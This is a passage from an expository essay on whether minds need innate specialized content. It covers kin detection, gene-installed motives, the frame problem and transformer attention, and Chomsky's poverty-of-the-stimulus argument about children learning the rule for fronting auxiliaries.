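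In *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, Öhman and Mineka (2001) later proposed an evolved fear module. It responds most readily to ancestral dangers, works automatically, largely resists conscious control and depends on a dedicated circuit around the amygdala. This is closer to Fodor's idea of a module than to Barrett and Kurzban's. But the monkeys seem to have inherited only a readiness to learn the fear, and they learned it from evidence they could observe.

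### How people recognize a sibling

Kinship is a better test because nobody can see relatedness. In *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007), the research behind the kinship index, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides asked more than 600 people about their families and how often they helped each sibling. They also asked how disgusting people found the idea of sex with each sibling, and how wrong they thought incest between other people was.

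One of the two cues in that theory, seeing one's mother care for a newborn sibling, is available only to older siblings. The researchers therefore predicted that older siblings would rely mainly on this cue, and that younger siblings would rely on how long the two had lived together.

The data fit this prediction well. People who had not seen the sibling as a newborn with their mother tended to help the sibling more, and feel more disgust, the more years they had lived together. In 128 pairs in which the older sibling answered, having seen the newborn with the mother correlated with helping at 0.32, and at 0.22 after controlling for years together. Years together correlated with helping at 0.24, but at only 0.04 after controlling for having seen the newborn with the mother. Even people who believed that a sibling was adopted or a stepsibling tended to help more, and feel more disgust, the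 longer they had lived together.

These are correlations in self-reports, and Lieberman and colleagues accept that an unidentified cue, closely tied to the two they measured, could be responsible. Sznycer and colleagues found the same pattern for helping, with support for both cues, in six studies in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina. Having seen one's father care for a newborn made no difference.

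Studies of unrelated children who grew up together suggest that living together in childhood makes people treat each other as siblings. Some Taiwanese families used to adopt an infant girl and raise her with the son she was to marry. These marriages produced fewer children than other marriages, although the families wanted them to succeed. Children who grew up in the same group on an Israeli kibbutz seldom married each other. Some scholars dispute this reading of the records.

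### Observable stand-ins for fitness

A learner does not need to observe fitness if it can observe something that correlated with fitness in its ancestors' environment. Pain correlates with injury, for example, and nausea with poison. As the work on innate reward signals showed, a general learner can do well by using such signals as proxies for fitness. An animal that is averse to mating with its childhood companions will mostly avoid inbreeding without knowing what inbreeding does.

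Cosmides and Tooby have a good answer. The learner cannot choose the stand-ins for itself. To discover that years of living together are a sign of kinship, a child would have to compare how long it has lived with various people with how closely it is actually related to them, which is what it is trying to find out. Lieberman and colleagues conclude that the cues must be part of the mind's evolved design.

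This shows that a mind with no innate standards could not regulate help or sexual desire according to kinship, except by luck or by copying people who already did. It does not show whether one learner or several act on the innate standards.

The stand-in might also be very crude. Jacob Cannell, who wrote *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, suggests that the brain could estimate kinship from how much of its own capacity it devotes to modeling a person, because people model those they know best in the most detail, and for most of history the people they knew best were mainly relatives. This idea is attractively simple because it needs no detector for mothers or newborns. But it does not easily explain why years of living together stop predicting help among people who saw their mother with the newborn. If familiarity were the only signal, more years together should still predict more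 help in this group.

### What culture can pass on

Natural selection is also not the only process that adds up results over generations. People hand down customs about whom to marry and what to eat, and a useful custom can spread even if nobody knows why it works. For example, families that forbid marriage between siblings may have healthier children, and neighbors may copy them for that reason or just because they are doing well. The fourth step of the argument is true, but the fifth does not follow from it, because custom can also carry information that no individual could have gathered. (Heyes's view, that culture builds specialized mechanisms as well, goes further still.)

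Sznycer and colleagues doubt that children learn about kinship this way. Kinship terms are imprecise, since "aunt" covers both a parent's sister and an uncle's wife. Many other animals recognize their relatives without words. Hamilton's rule also implies that a mother has reason to teach her children the wrong weights to place on their relatives' welfare.

The point about mothers applies only to some lessons. When a mother warns her son about snakes or poisonous berries, their interests almost entirely coincide, because his death would be a disaster for her too. Culture could easily supply this kind of knowledge, and Cosmides and Tooby's argument doesn't imply otherwise. The interests of teacher and child conflict over how to divide help within the family. The Taiwanese marriages suggest that culture also has a limited influence on desire, since the couples seem to have felt an aversion even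 though custom and family pressure both favored the match.

### Whether genes can point to a learned concept

If natural selection did have to supply certain motives, genes must have some way of installing them. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that genes have no direct way to install most human motives. His argument starts with an engineer who wants to build an AI system that values trees. After training, the system's network will probably contain something like the concept of a tree, but nobody can say beforehand which weights will encode it. So nobody can write a program in advance that finds the concept and attaches a reward to it.

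According to Turner, the genome faces the same problem with the brain, and Byrnes's design was meant to solve it. The neurons that encode the concept of death will differ from one child to the next, so genes cannot build a circuit that produces fear whenever those neurons fire. The same goes for thoughts of family, of being cheated, or of being unfaithful to a partner. Evolutionary psychologists have proposed specialized mechanisms for many of the problems on Turner's list.

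Turner makes an exception for the senses. The nerves from the eye run to predictable places, so genes could build a circuit there that responds to a rough pattern, such as a face, and triggers a reward.

People born blind care about others, even though their brains are organized very differently. Turner cites this as evidence against the idea that brains develop so similarly that the concept of a person ends up in roughly the same place in everyone, where a circuit could check for it. If caring about others depended on such a circuit, people born blind should not care about others. Turner presents all this as an inference, not a proof, and has estimated a 3 to 8 percent chance that genes do have access to several interesting mental events.

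Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objects that if genes could not produce anything they were unable to locate afterwards, they could not produce a spine or a retina either. Genes build slightly different versions of an organ and the better versions spread, so genes never have to locate the parts of a finished organ. Nobody fully understands how genes build a finger, so difficulty imagining how they could code for a fear of death is no evidence that they can't. Miller calls the argument he is rejecting an argument from failure of imagination, a phrase he takes from the biologist Richard Dawkins.

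The comparison with the spine is not convincing. A spine develops in the same place in every embryo, whereas the position and content of a concept depend on a person's experience. Turner's claim is about that difference, and it is compatible with natural selection having made people avoid death in many ways. Miller is more convincing in warning that development often achieves things that nobody can explain. Turner bases the conclusion partly on being unable to think of a workable mechanism, but evolution has had much longer to produce one.

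Miller's other objection is that values are heritable. Heritability is the share of the differences among people, in a particular population, that goes with genetic differences:

heritability = genetic variance / total variance.

Miller cites a 2015 review of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49. The figure for political values is about 0.4. Studies also find that genes influence food preferences, religiosity and moral attitudes. Miller takes this as evidence against the idea that people inherit only a few simple drives and learn all their other values.

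But heritability does not show how genes have their effect. Skill at basketball is probably heritable, largely because height is. Having two feet is about as innate as a trait can be, but its heritability is close to zero, because most people with fewer than two lost one through accident or illness. Turner replies that skill at mathematics is heritable too, though nobody supposes that genes encode algebra. Genes might change how fast parts of the brain learn, or how strong certain innate rewards are. Steven Byrnes adds that people with different innate rewards would gradually arrive at different opinions and ways of life, which would also explain why many traits become more heritable with age. So the twin studies refute the view that genes have no influence on values, which is not a view Turner holds.

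### Crude cues that train later concepts

The genome could also influence a concept indirectly, as in Byrnes's example of the flinch and the spider. A newly hatched chick follows the first large moving thing that stays nearby, which is nearly always its mother. An innate circuit picks out that crude pattern, and the chick then learns in detail what its mother looks like. Cannell calls this proxy matching. The innate cue only has to single out the right thing at the right time, because the details are learned. As one would predict, a chick that meets a human first may follow the human instead.

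In one variation proposed by others in the same debate, the genome in effect stores a few rough examples of a thing, and the brain connects a reward to whichever neurons respond to them most strongly. In another, similar to Byrnes's proposal, the cortex learns partly by predicting the activity of the body's older circuits for hunger, fear and pain, which would tie its concept of an armed stranger to fear from the start. Turner accepts that genes can use sensory cues in this way, but doubts that it works for abstract cases such as being cheated, where it is hard to think of a simple sensation that reliably accompanies the experience.

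Some of the evidence on prepared learning fits this picture better than the rest. Taste and nausea reach the brain along fixed nerves, and a toy snake has a distinctive shape, so Turner's argument allows genes to specify detectors for them. The kinship cue is harder to detect, because "my mother is caring for a newborn" is not a sensation and a child has to learn who its mother is. Genes could still build a detector in stages, if an infant first attaches to whoever feeds and holds it, and a later mechanism responds to any baby that gets the same treatment from that person. Nobody has traced such a chain in the human brain. If it exists, it is more specific than a general preference for familiar company, but it doesn't require a gene that encodes the concept "sister".

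## Combinatorial explosion and the frame problem

If an animal can do any of ten things at each moment and plans twenty moments ahead, it has 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences to consider, because each step multiplies the number by ten. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need about 3,200 years to check them all, and one more step would make it 32,000 years. Computer scientists call this growth combinatorial explosion, and it is the third of Cosmides and Tooby's reasons for thinking that a mind of purely general mechanisms could not have evolved.

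Cosmides and Tooby argue that a content-free learner "must evaluate all alternatives it can define", which no animal has time to do. In 1992, Tooby and Cosmides imagined a person who picks one of 100 behaviors every minute, such as raising an arm or tossing a book. There are a trillion possible sequences after six minutes and 10<sup>120</sup> after an hour, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

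Most of those sequences would kill the person within hours, days or weeks, so the freedom to do anything is no advantage in itself. Tooby and Cosmides compare this freedom to the plasticity of a lump of clay, which can take any shape but has no tendency to take a useful one. To respond well to circumstances, an animal needs a goal, such as finding food, and a way to work out which responses are likely to achieve it. Tooby and Cosmides accuse defenders of the Standard Social Science Model of confusing the absence of limits on behavior with the ability to behave appropriately.

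The argument from combinatorial explosion combines two difficulties, one about time and one about evidence. Planning takes too long if there are too many plans to check. A child who hears an unfamiliar word has too little evidence, because an unlimited number of meanings fit the occasion on which she heard it. A faster brain would help with planning but not with learning the word, because even if the child could examine every possible meaning, many would still fit equally well.

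### Dennett's robots

Tooby and Cosmides connect combinatorial explosion with what AI researchers call the frame problem. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates the problem in *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has its spare battery on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this fact in its memory, but never works out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

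The designers build a second robot, R1D1, that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the color of the walls. They program a third robot, R2D1, to sort relevant implications from irrelevant ones. Its bomb also goes off, while it sits outside the room adding thousands of implications to a list of things to ignore.

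The frame problem began as a narrower puzzle about logic that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. If someone paints a box blue and then moves it to the garden, people take for granted that it is still blue. A program that reasons by ordinary logic cannot conclude this unless a programmer has stated that moving things does not change their color. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties, the program needs nearly 100,000 such statements, called frame axioms.

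The obvious remedy is a default rule that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does, but this rule has endless exceptions. Dennett points out that a robot using it to plan a midnight snack might carry a plate of turkey to the table and expect the turkey to stay in the kitchen. Ordinary logic cannot express a rule with an open-ended list of exceptions, so researchers developed new kinds of logic that can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the technical problem is now more or less solved. Philosophers still debate the broader question behind Dennett's story, which is how a thinker can use only what is relevant without first examining everything that isn't.

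Tooby and Cosmides conclude that minds need built-in content. They report that researchers could not get programs to do even simple tasks, such as moving a few blocks, without giving them a good deal of "innate knowledge" about the world. They call such built-in structures frames. A frame for objects, for example, represents the world as solid things that cannot pass through one another, and a frame for coalitions represents people as members of two opposing sides, as in a war or a football game. Tooby and Cosmides argue that a system needs some frames before it can learn anything from the world, and that an animal can get these only from natural selection, whereas a computer can get them from programmers.

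Dennett traces the frame problem's name to the frame axioms, whereas they trace it to these frames. The difference affects the argument. Dennett's robots already have plenty of knowledge, so more content would not solve their problem. He imagines giving R1D1 the correct probability of every effect of its actions, including a probability of 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. The robot would still have to find that fact among all the others before the bomb went off. Dennett writes that "a walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff" unless it can find the right piece of knowledge at the right time.

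### Fodor's opposite conclusion

Tooby and Cosmides cite Fodor on the frame problem, but Fodor thought the problem counted against explaining thought by specialized modules. He argued in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985) that perception can ignore most of what a person knows because it is encapsulated, but that thinking cannot.

Anything a person knows might be relevant to a decision. Whether to cross a river can depend on yesterday's rain in the hills, or on a cousin's quarrel with the people on the other side. A module that had information only about rivers would miss the quarrel, but a module that could consult everything the person knows would no longer be encapsulated, so it would face the frame problem like any other system. Fodor complained that psychologists who tried to explain thinking with "scripts, plans, frames, schemata, special-purpose heuristics" had missed this ability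 to draw on any knowledge, which he thought most needed explaining.

According to the philosopher Murray Clarke in *The Mind Almost Works That Way*, perhaps Fodor's central objection to Cosmides and Tooby is that modules lack the information needed to assess how simple an explanation is. People often accept a belief because it best explains what they have seen, which depends partly on how simple it is. But simplicity is a property of a whole set of beliefs. A guess that looks simple on its own may require complicated changes to the person's other beliefs, and a module with a small private store of information cannot detect this.

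In 2000 Fodor added that something has to send each problem to the right module. A module for catching cheats is useful only if the mind first recognizes that it is dealing with a bargain, and recognizing this may take as much general intelligence as catching the cheat does. Fodor concluded that nobody knew how any computer-like process could produce human thought, not that the mind must be a content-free learner.

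In *So How Does the Mind Work*, the psychologist Steven Pinker replied to Fodor's attack on his book *How the Mind Works*. He argued that Fodor had set the standard too high by modeling reasoning on science, which is the work of a whole community over a very long time. One person's common sense achieves much less, so there may be no gap for a theory of the mind to explain. This is a fair point about how well people reason. Pinker also says that his specialized systems are not encapsulated modules like Fodor's. But a module can safely ignore most information only because it is encapsulated. Specialized systems without encapsulation need some other way to find what is relevant, and it is unclear why this would be easier for them than for a general system.

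Conversely, a system can be encapsulated without being specialized. Wheeler and Atkinson observe in *Domains, Brains and Evolution* that evolution could have given a general-purpose mechanism access to only a limited body of information. The mechanism would then ignore everything else as effectively as a specialized one does.

### The library and its catalog

Samuels proposed the Library Model, in which general reasoning processes consult innate bodies of information, in reply to all three of Cosmides and Tooby's reasons against domain-general learning. He argues that combinatorial explosion, like the problem of defining error, is a problem only for a learner with no innate content. A general mechanism can use innate information to rule out possibilities.

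A modest amount of information can greatly reduce the search. Suppose the animal at the start of this section has innate information that rules out eight of its ten options at every step. It then has 2<sup>20</sup> sequences to check, or about a million, and the computer that needed 3,200 years finishes in a thousandth of a second. The arithmetic is the same whether a specialized mechanism rules out the eight options or a general mechanism does so by consulting a specialized list.

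Cosmides and Tooby concede in their conclusion that general mechanisms could have produced adaptive behavior, but only if they were embedded among specialized ones that "have domain-specific procedures, or operate over domain-specific representations, or both". The second option is very close to the Library Model, since a mechanism could count as specialized just by using specialized information. Wheeler and Atkinson think this concession comes close to contradicting the claim that general mechanisms could not have produced adaptive behavior. In their defense, Cosmides and Tooby aimed the argument from combinatorial explosion only at a content-free learner, but an argument with that narrow a target doesn't establish massive modularity.

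However, Dennett's walking encyclopedia is a problem for Samuels's argument. A mind with innate information about snakes still has to recognize when to use it. Rules about relevance would be more stored information, so the mind would need further rules to decide which of those rules were relevant. Samuels shows that innate information could narrow a search, but doesn't explain how a general mechanism would find the right information in time.

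Wheeler and Atkinson give a real example of a machine that managed this in a limited way. Shakey, an early robot, moved blocks between rooms. Its central planner was a general-purpose program, and its designers gave it knowledge about rooms and blocks. Shakey worked, which shows that general mechanisms with built-in information do not always succumb to the frame problem. But it was painfully slow, and it worked in a world where nothing else moved and the designers had already decided what was relevant. (Later robots built from specialized parts were faster, which supports the argument from efficiency.)

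### What a general learner has to assume

The original inference is also mistaken, because a system without specialized content does not have to evaluate every alternative. Suppose a combination lock has twenty dials with ten digits each. If the lock gives no feedback until every digit is right, a thief may need 10<sup>20</sup> attempts. If each dial clicks when it reaches the correct digit, the thief needs at most 200. The thief's method is to change one thing at a time and keep whatever helps. This requires no knowledge of what is in the safe, but it works only if the lock gives feedback on partial progress.

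The computer scientist David Wolpert showed that every learner depends on its assumptions happening to fit the world. Suppose a forager knows of eight kinds of berry and has learned whether five of them are safe. The other three could be safe or poisonous in eight combinations. If these combinations are all equally likely, every method of guessing will get an average of 1.5 of the three berries right. A forager who assumes that similar berries have similar effects will do no better than one who assumes the opposite.

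In *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), Wolpert proved that every learning method does equally well on cases it has not seen, when performance is averaged over all possible problems and each is counted equally. He and William Macready proved a similar result for search in 1997. These no-free-lunch theorems support Tooby and Cosmides's earlier, informal argument that a perfectly general problem-solver could use only what is true "in any conceivable universe", which is almost nothing. A learner that does better than chance must have an inductive bias that suits its world.

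That bias does not have to be about snakes, siblings or grammar. Micah Goldblum and colleagues made this reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023). The theorem counts every possible problem equally, and nearly all possible problems are pure noise. For example, fewer than one in 500 strings of zeros and ones can be produced by a computer program at least ten digits shorter than the string itself. But real data, such as photographs, sentences and medical records, are full of regularities, so a computer can compress them a great deal.

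A learner biased toward simple patterns will therefore tend to do well on many real problems across subjects. Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks have this bias. Networks designed for images could also find regularities in unrelated kinds of data, including tables of numbers. Even untrained language models with random weights tended to produce simpler sequences than chance would.

A content-free learner can have an inductive bias, such as a preference for simplicity, while starting with no information about any particular subject. Language models also have more specific biases, some of which come from the network's design. Cosmides and Tooby were right that a learner needs "privileged hypotheses", but wrong to assume that only specialized knowledge could supply them.

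### How trained networks avoid exhaustive search

A network with only 1,000 weights, each limited to ten values, could take 10<sup>1000</sup> forms, and large models have billions of weights. Gradient descent repeatedly improves a single network instead of comparing these possible networks. The training program works backward through the network's arithmetic to find the slope of the loss for all the weights at once, which takes about twice as much computation as running the network forward.

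Like the clicks in the lock, these slopes guide the search, and they exist because the loss gives partial credit. A network that raises the probability of the correct word from 0.01 to 0.02 is still nearly always wrong, but its loss falls from 4.6 to 3.9, so the change counts as an improvement. Gradient descent is useless against a password, because a guess with one wrong character is refused in the same way as a guess with every character wrong. Even when there is partial credit, gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best possible network, and researchers only partly understand why it so often finds a good one.

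A trained model also has a vast number of alternatives when it writes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible twenty-token answers. The model calculates a probability for every token that could come first, the program picks one, and the process repeats for the next position. A twenty-token answer therefore requires calculating two million probabilities. The model never evaluates most of the possible answers, because training has made their opening words improbable.

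This leaves the question of relevance. Most language models use a design called the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its central operation, attention, controls how much each earlier token affects the processing of the current one. The network calculates a list of numbers called a query for the current token, and a list called a key for each token it might draw on. The score *s* for an earlier token *j* depends on how well its key matches the query:

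*s*<sub>*j*</sub> = (*q* · *k*<sub>*j*</sub>) / √*d*,

where *q* is the query, *k*<sub>*j*</sub> is the key, *d* is the length of the lists, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The network then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

*a*<sub>*j*</sub> = e<sup>*s*<sub>*j*</sub></sup> / (the sum of e<sup>*s*</sup> over all the tokens).

Suppose a model has read a description of Dennett's room and must predict where the bomb is after the robot pulls out the wagon. For simplicity, assume that only three earlier tokens matter, "wagon" with a score of 4, "battery" with 1 and "walls" with 0. Their weights are then about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The network combines information from the three tokens in these proportions, so most of it comes from "wagon" and almost none from "walls". A large model does this many times in each layer, with different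 queries and keys.

The network does calculate a score for everything in the text, including the walls, but each score takes little computation. Scoring a text of 1,000 tokens once requires about 500,000 comparisons, and doubling the length quadruples the work, which is not a combinatorial explosion. R2D1 was so slow because it had to deduce whether each fact was relevant. A transformer instead computes relevance by multiplication, using weights shaped by training. It doesn't have to look up a rule for choosing a relevance rule, so it avoids the regress that threatened Samuels's library.

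This also goes some way toward meeting Fodor's challenge. A model's attention is not limited to one subject, so a remark about a cousin's quarrel can affect what it predicts about crossing a river. Fodor could still object that a working system is not an explanation, since nobody can fully state the rule a large model uses to pick out what is relevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the frame problem gets much of its importance from the assumption that thinking consists of computation over stored representations, though some philosophers argue that it arises for neural networks too. Models sometimes overlook relevant facts, but so do people. Dennett gives the example of people who plan how to move a piano and then find that it won't fit.

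### What survives

When Cosmides and Tooby wrote in 1994 that ancestral problems would defeat any modern AI system, they were right about the systems of the time. In *Evolutionizing the Cognitive Sciences*, a reply to critics, Tooby and Cosmides (1998) similarly wrote that there were problems no "presently proposed" general design could solve. But in 1992 they had gone much further. They mocked the hope that each decade's new technology, including neural networks, would rescue the content-free mind, and called the need for specialized content "a logical inevitability" in every technology, a claim that covers today's models too.

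Mathematical proof is a demanding test of the argument from combinatorial explosion, because there are so many possible proofs. There are about 10<sup>1700</sup> ways to arrange 1,000 symbols from an alphabet of 50, and almost none of them prove anything. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some famously difficult problems exactly. No system could have found the proof by checking every possible one. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof invents a completely new construction.

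The model had learned a great deal of mathematics from human writing before it found the proof, so it was no longer content-free. But Cosmides and Tooby's argument is about what a learner must have before it starts to learn, and the model gained this knowledge in training. The proof therefore refutes the general claim that a system must begin with specialized content to find a solution among the alternatives. It doesn't show that AI can do the things on their 1994 list, such as foraging, raising children or avoiding predators.

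The argument from combinatorial explosion still holds in a weaker form. Every learner needs an inductive bias that suits its environment, and feedback on whether it is getting closer to a solution. A language model acquiring knowledge from text gets this feedback from each next word, but feedback on actions is often missing. A woman who shares food with her brother gets no signal from the world that she has given the right amount, and an animal killed by a lion cannot learn from having almost escaped. Evolved feelings such as fear and affection can provide feedback that the environment does not.

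The bias must also be strong enough for the amount of experience available. A large language model learns from trillions of tokens, far more words than anyone hears in a lifetime. A general preference for simplicity may be enough with that much evidence but too weak for a child.

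## The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

Within a few years, children learn the grammar of their language, including details that nobody teaches them. From the 1960s on, Noam Chomsky argued that what children hear is too thin to explain this. His argument from the poverty of the stimulus runs roughly as follows:

1. Children come to know a certain generalization about their language.
2. What they have heard fits this generalization, but it fits rival generalizations too.
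3. Children reliably settle on the right one anyway.
4. So something in the child, other than the evidence, favors the right one.
5. The child did not learn this bias from earlier experience.
6. The bias is specific to language.
7. So children have innate constraints that are specific to language.

Almost everyone accepts something like the fourth step, because every learner needs an inductive bias. The fifth and sixth steps need separate support.

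An example from the philosopher Gabe Dupre's *Innateness and Language* shows why the sixth step does. Infants a few months old hear a sharp boundary between "b" and "p", although the sounds shade into each other. This boundary need not reflect innate knowledge of language, because in 1975 Patricia Kuhl and James Miller found that chinchillas, which have no language, hear a similar boundary between "d" and "t".

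### Which auxiliary to front

Chomsky's best-known example is the English yes/no question. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?", with the auxiliary (a verb such as "is", "can" or "will") at the front. A child who has noticed this pattern could describe it with any of three rules:

| Rule | "The dog is hungry" | "The dog that is barking is hungry" |
|---|---|---|
| Front the first auxiliary | Is the dog hungry? | Is the dog that barking is hungry? |
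| Front any auxiliary | Is the dog hungry? | Either question |
| Front the auxiliary of the main clause | Is the dog hungry? | Is the dog that is barking hungry? |

Only the last rule is right, but all three give the same result for simple sentences. To apply the right rule, a speaker has to treat "the dog that is barking" as a single phrase and find the auxiliary that goes with it. Linguists call such rules structure-dependent because they refer to how words group into phrases, not just their order.

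Chomsky thought a learner who knew nothing about language would try the first-auxiliary rule, since it requires only finding the first item of a certain kind in a sequence. Phrases are harder to find because speakers do not reliably mark where phrases begin and end. He also thought a person could easily go through life without hearing a question that ruled out the first-auxiliary rule. He concluded that the innate language faculty cannot even represent a rule about the leftmost word.

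Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, tested the prediction by having thirty children aged three to five ask questions of this kind. The children made mistakes, such as using an extra auxiliary ("Is the man who is hungry is ordering dinner?"), but they did not ask questions like "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" After a second experiment on the mistakes, Crain and Nakayama concluded that children "unerringly" adopt structure-dependent rules.

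Children do sometimes move the wrong auxiliary when they form a question. In *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*, Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008) tested somewhat older children than an earlier study had, using different auxiliaries, and about one question in twenty contained this error, such as "Can the boy who run fast can jump high?" The choice of auxiliary may explain the difference. English speakers hardly ever begin a relative clause with "that barking" or "who smoking", but they often begin one with "who run". So the younger children in the earlier study may have been avoiding an unfamiliar pair of words rather than a type of rule.

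Familiar word pairs are not the whole explanation, though. In 2005 Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen reported that a program correctly classified 96 percent of its test questions using only counts of short word sequences in speech to children. The linguist Lisa Pearl writes in *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears* that later work showed this result was lucky, because the same program failed on a wider range of questions.

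### Four kinds of evidence

Whether the stimulus is poor depends on what counts as evidence. Evidence can be positive, showing what a language allows, or negative, showing what it rules out. It can also be direct, or indirect if the child has to make a further inference to use it.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | Someone asks, "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" | A parent tells the child that a question was wrong |
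| **Indirect** | Other sentences also treat "the dog that is barking" as a unit | A parent rewords the child's mistake, or the child notices that nobody else talks that way |

Parents seldom correct grammar explicitly, and children seem to ignore the corrections they get. Supporters of Chomsky's argument have therefore often assumed that children learn only from direct positive evidence. On that assumption, no amount of speech could rule out the "any auxiliary" rule, because that rule allows every sentence that the correct rule allows.

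But a learner can also use the absence of a form as evidence. Bayes' theorem states how evidence *D* should change the odds between two hypotheses, *A* and *B*:

*p*(*A* | *D*) / *p*(*B* | *D*) = [*p*(*A*) / *p*(*B*)] × [*p*(*D* | *A*) / *p*(*D* | *B*)].

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the evidence. The second compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Let *A* be the main-clause rule and *B* the "any auxiliary" rule, and suppose that speakers following *B* would choose each auxiliary half the time. A child then hears ten questions in which *B* allows either of two auxiliaries to be fronted, and the speaker fronts the main-clause auxiliary in all ten. The probability of this is 1 under *A* and (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024, under *B*. The odds in favor of *A*, the correct rule, are now 1,024 times what they were, even though nobody has told the child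 that any sentence is ungrammatical.

*Variability, negative evidence, and the acquisition of verb argument constructions* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott, 2010) applied this kind of reasoning to verbs. English speakers say "gave the museum the money" but not "donated the museum the money". A learner who has often heard "donate", but never in the second pattern, can infer that the pattern is not allowed with that verb.

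### How often children hear a decisive question

*Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments* (Pullum and Scholz, 2002) examined four standard examples of stimulus poverty and concluded that none of them held up. Pullum and Scholz found that at least five of the first 500 questions in a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text were decisive. Newspaper text is not typical of what young children hear, but they also found examples in recorded speech to a child, such as "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" The speaker has fronted "is", from the main clause, and left "was" in place.

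Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, agreed that linguists should count decisive sentences, but thought the counts supported Chomsky. In recordings of adults talking to two children, they estimated that between 0.045 and 0.068 percent of sentences were decisive, or about one in 1,500 to 2,200. To judge whether this was enough, they looked at two other pieces of grammar that children master at about age three. The decisive sentences for those made up about 1.2 percent of what children heard, roughly 20 times the share for the question rule. By this standard, children learn the question rule much too early to have learned it from decisive sentences.

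However, some children may hear these rare sentences every day. Pearl cites an estimate that young children in professional households hear 487 utterances an hour, or more than 5,000 in an eleven-hour day. At Legate and Yang's rates, that would include two to four decisive questions. Most of these are probably questions with words like "where", since the psychologist Brian MacWhinney found only one decisive yes/no question in about three million utterances to children. To learn from the questions with words like "where", a child would have to assume that they follow the same rule as yes/no questions.

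Supporters of the argument also reply that some children hear much less speech than others, and that if even one child learns the rule without hearing enough decisive questions, that child's success still needs explaining. Legate and Yang argue that a learner sensitive enough to pick up such rare sentences would also pick up slips of the tongue. Whether this is a problem depends on how the learner weighs evidence, so counting sentences cannot settle the dispute without a theory of learning.

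### A learner with no preference for phrases

In *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011) used a Bayesian model to test whether the bias a learner needs must be specific to language. Their learner looked for the grammar that best accounted for everything the child heard, rather than trying to find the question rule separately.

The data were 21,671 sentences that adults had said to a boy called Adam. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, which left 2,336 different sentence patterns, and compared several types of grammar. One was a list of all the patterns. Another let any part of speech follow any other. Regular grammars built sentences word by word in one direction, and phrase-structure grammars built them from phrases that could contain other phrases. The model scored each grammar *G* of type *T* on the data *D*:

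*p*(*G*, *T* | *D*) ∝ *p*(*D* | *G*) × *p*(*G* | *T*) × *p*(*T*).

Here ∝ means "is proportional to". The researchers gave every type the same starting probability *p*(*T*), so the learner had no initial preference for phrases. The term *p*(*G* | *T*) was higher for simpler grammars, and *p*(*D* | *G*) was the probability of Adam's sentences under the grammar. The list fitted the data perfectly but was extremely complicated, while the grammar that allowed any order was simple but fitted badly.

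Phrase-structure grammars gave the best balance. To see why, suppose that it takes ten rules to describe English noun phrases, such as "the big dog", and that these phrases can occur in three places: before the verb, after the verb and after a preposition. A word-by-word grammar has to repeat the ten rules for each place, because what comes next is different each time, so it needs 30 rules. A phrase-structure grammar states the ten rules once and adds three to say where noun phrases can go, for a total of 13. (The numbers are made up, but the saving is real.)

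A few hours of conversation were enough data for the model to select a phrase-structure grammar. Unlike the best word-by-word grammars, that grammar also produced correct questions such as "Is the dog that is barking hungry?", although the data contained no questions of this type. The ordinary sentences in the data had provided indirect positive evidence about how to form them.

The learner did need a bias, but that bias was a preference for simplicity, which is useful for learning about anything. So Chomsky's sixth step does not follow from his fourth, even in the example that made the argument famous.

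This doesn't show that children learn grammar in the same way. Perfors and colleagues wrote the phrase-structure grammars by hand and used a computer search only to improve them, so the model does not explain how a child would find a good grammar among all the possible ones. Neural networks trained on child-sized amounts of text have to do this without hand-written grammars. The model also started with words sorted into parts of speech and the ability to represent phrases inside phrases. A defender of Chomsky could say that this ability is the innate linguistic equipment. Perfors and colleagues reply that people also use nested structures to think about family trees, organizations and plans. Pearl regards it as an open question whether a learner needs innate knowledge of language to come up with the right set of candidate grammars.

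### Harder cases for a general learner

Other examples are more favorable to Chomsky. Someone who hears "Ana bought bread and milk" can ask "What did Ana buy?" but not "What did Ana buy bread and?" Dupre notes that linguists have found such restrictions in every language they have examined, and that it is hard to think of anything similar outside language. Critics suggest that questions like the second one sound wrong because they overload memory or disrupt the way conversation presents information.

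A preference for simplicity may also be too weak. English speakers can shorten "want to" to "wanna" in "Who do you want to rescue?" but not in "Who do you want to do the rescuing?" In 2010 Anne Hsu and Nick Chater estimated that a learner relying on simplicity would need to hear thousands of years of speech to learn this distinction. Children must have some further help, which could be an innate bias or something learned from other parts of the language.

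Deaf children whose families do not sign invent systems of gestures that share many structural properties with spoken languages, even though they have no language to copy. As with the chinchillas, this is evidence for an innate contribution but does not show that the contribution is specific to language.

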